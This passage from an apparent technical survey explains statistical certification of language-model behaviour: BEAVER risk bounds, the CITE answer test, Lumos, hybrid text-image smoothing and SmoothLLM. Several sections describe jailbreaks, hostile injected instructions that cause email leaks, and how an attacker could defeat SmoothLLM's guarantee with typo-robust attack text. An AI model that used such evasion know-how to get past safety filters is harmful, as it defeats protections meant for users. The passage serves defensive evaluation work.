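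The limit of 32 tokens (16 for the email task) is a serious restriction. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the probability of even the most likely reply falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens, and BEAVER can't resolve anything longer. At the tested lengths, it took a reasonable two minutes or so per prompt. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, and its bounds hold only for ordinary random sampling from them, without settings that make likely tokens even more likely.

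Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before a shorter answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sample the chain and then use BEAVER only on the answer. In tests on two such models, they looked at chains that contained a draft of secure code. After 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure, which someone reading only the chain would have missed.

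### Certifying the most frequent answer

The third approach also keeps the prompt fixed, but is used to determine which answer the model gives most often. It suits mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, where the reasoning varies but software can extract a short final answer. Taking a vote over many replies often improves accuracy on such problems.

Ordinary confidence bounds require a fixed sample size, so they aren't guaranteed to hold if the tester stops as soon as one answer is clearly ahead. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that stays valid whenever the tester stops and doesn't need a list of possible answers. The tester names one answer in advance and uses the test to try to certify that this answer is more probable than any other.

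The first part of the test works like a bet. Start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1 + λ whenever the named answer appears, and by 1 − λ whenever a particular rival does. Other answers leave it unchanged. After N_r appearances of the named answer and N_a of the rival, the stake is

(1 + λ)^N_r · (1 − λ)^N_a.

If the rival is at least as probable as the named answer, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. The tester can check after every reply because this bound covers the whole sequence of replies. CITE combines several values of λ because the best one depends on unknown probabilities.

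An answer that hasn't appeared yet might still be the most probable one, so CITE also computes an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. For a total error level of 5%, this bound after t replies is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most 1/60. An answer with probability u stays unseen for t replies with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. Dividing by u gives rarer answers a smaller share of the permitted error, so the total stays within its limit even if there are infinitely many possible answers. The bound is about 24% after 20 replies and 6.6% after 100.

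CITE certifies the named answer when the stake against the strongest observed rival reaches 60 and a lower bound on the named answer's probability exceeds the bound for unseen answers. The stake test and the two bounds each use a third of the 5% allowed error probability. Suppose the named answer appears 16 times in 20 replies, one rival appears three times and another answer appears once. With λ = 0.5, the stake is 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5³ ≈ 82, which is above 60. The same betting method with λ = 1 gives a lower bound of about 48% for the named answer, which exceeds the 24% bound for unseen answers, so CITE certifies it.

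The number of replies needed depends on the named answer's probability and its lead over the runner-up, but not on how many other answers exist. This helps when wrong answers are scattered. For example, an answer with 30% of the probability can qualify if its closest rival has 10%. An earlier method, the Martingale Majority Certificate, requires something closer to a majority.

Ota and colleagues tested CITE on two open models. On emergency-room cases, it certified the most frequent answer of Qwen3-30B at least 98% of the time, after an average of about 12 replies. On olympiad science problems, the other model gave around 250 different answers per problem. With up to 1,024 replies, CITE certified an answer about twice as often as the older method. CITE and every other method tested performed poorly in simulations where the top two answers were nearly tied.

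The certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct or that it would stay the same if the prompt changed. The tester can take the named answer from a first batch of replies, as long as the test uses new ones. If each reply came from a newly perturbed copy of the prompt, CITE would certify the winner of a vote over such copies, but not a radius, because it shows that the winner leads but not by how much.

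### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A developer may want to know how often a model misbehaves across many prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a small programming language for stating claims about this rate precisely. A Lumos program describes how to draw a random prompt, what to do with the reply and what counts as success.

One program tests three-turn conversations. It uses a network of harmful questions, with links between those on related subjects. Each run follows links to pick three different questions and puts them to the model in turn, with the conversation so far included. The run succeeds only if a judge finds all three replies safe. Lumos repeats the run independently and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate.

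Chaudhary and colleagues require a judge that keeps no memory between runs and doesn't change during the test, so that the runs are independent and their distribution stays fixed. A judge model that sees its earlier verdicts violates the first condition, and a commercial judge violates the second if its provider updates it during the test. Lumos doesn't correct for a judge's mistakes, so the interval describes the judge's verdicts, including any mistaken ones.

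Chaudhary and colleagues report that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave incorrect and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. This is strong evidence about the scenes their program generates, but as an average, it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular scene or show how the failures are spread across scenes.

BEAVER assesses each prompt separately, so its results can show how failures are spread across prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 prompts at random, count the risky ones and compute an interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. BEAVER's results have no sampling error, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Prompts that BEAVER leaves undecided count as not risky, which can make the lower bound too low but never too high.

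For the email task, at least 42% of the prompts are risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. A prompt is risky if the probability of a violation is above 10%. If 42% of prompts are risky, the chance of a leak on a random prompt is therefore above 4.2%, and it may be much higher. The paper's introduction gives the 42% figure for all three tasks, but for some models the lower bounds in its results are 27% on code and 14% on toxicity.

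These claims depend heavily on the chosen distribution. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues combined 32 to 50 requests with 100 to 200 hostile instructions, which gives a few thousand possible prompts. A model could do much better on ordinary requests, or much worse against an attacker who writes new instructions.

### Attacks on text and images together

LLaVA's certificate covers changes to the image while the text stays fixed. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify against changes to both at once. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee robustness when both change together.

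To see why, suppose 80% of altered copies get the correct label. Each copy hides a given word with probability 0.9 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image. An attacker may change one word, move the image by 0.7σ, or do both. The lowest possible vote shares are:

| Attack | Lowest share for the correct label |
|---|---|
| One word | 0.70 |
| Image only | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.47 |

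The label keeps its majority under either attack alone but can lose it under both together. In the worst case for the combined attack, correct votes making up 0.10 of the total depend on copies that show the changed word, and these are lost. The remaining correct votes, 0.70 of the total, come from the 90% of copies that hide the word, and are placed where moving the image would remove the most of them.

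Delattre and colleagues compute this worst case by extending Chen and colleagues' knapsack argument from text to text-image pairs. With text alone, many copies tie in the knapsack's ranking. The image noise breaks the ties, so the worst case is described by a single cutoff that a program can find quickly.

The experiments with hybrid smoothing certify the "unsafe" label of LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, on memes whose text and picture are harmless separately but hateful together. The attacker may add tokens after the text and change the image. On 100 examples that at least one method could certify, hybrid smoothing had an average certified image radius of 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers only the image. It certified against an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that covers only the text. When the attacker could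 replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 replacements, so most examples weren't certified against even one.

This guarantee is much weaker than one about the majority vote. It ensures only that the share of copies labelled unsafe stays above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 22,000, a threshold taken from Chen and colleagues. A filter relying on it would have to block an input when only a tiny share of its copies looks unsafe, and would probably block some harmless inputs too. It would also need far more than the 10,000 copies used in the experiments, because if the true share were at the threshold, 10,000 copies would include none labelled unsafe about 63% of the time.

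An attack within the certified limits apparently got an average of about 74% of copies labelled safe. This didn't break the certificate, but it would have defeated a majority vote on many of those inputs. Certification took about 500 seconds per input, roughly three times as long as for images alone.

### A certificate that assumes the attack is fragile

SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the replies comply. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that this isn't true for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The attack success rate fell steadily as more characters changed but didn't reach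 zero.

The paper therefore assumes only that an attack changed in this way succeeds with probability at most ε, and derives a lower bound on how often the vote blocks it. For one attack on Llama 2, it estimates that changing six characters brings the success rate below 5%, and recommends ten copies of the prompt for a 95% guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if attacks are this fragile, which the defender can measure for known attacks but not for new ones. An attacker could break this assumption by searching for text that still works after random typos. An average success rate can also hide exceptions. If one attack text in 20 always works and the others never do, the average is 5%, but adding more copies will not stop the one that works.
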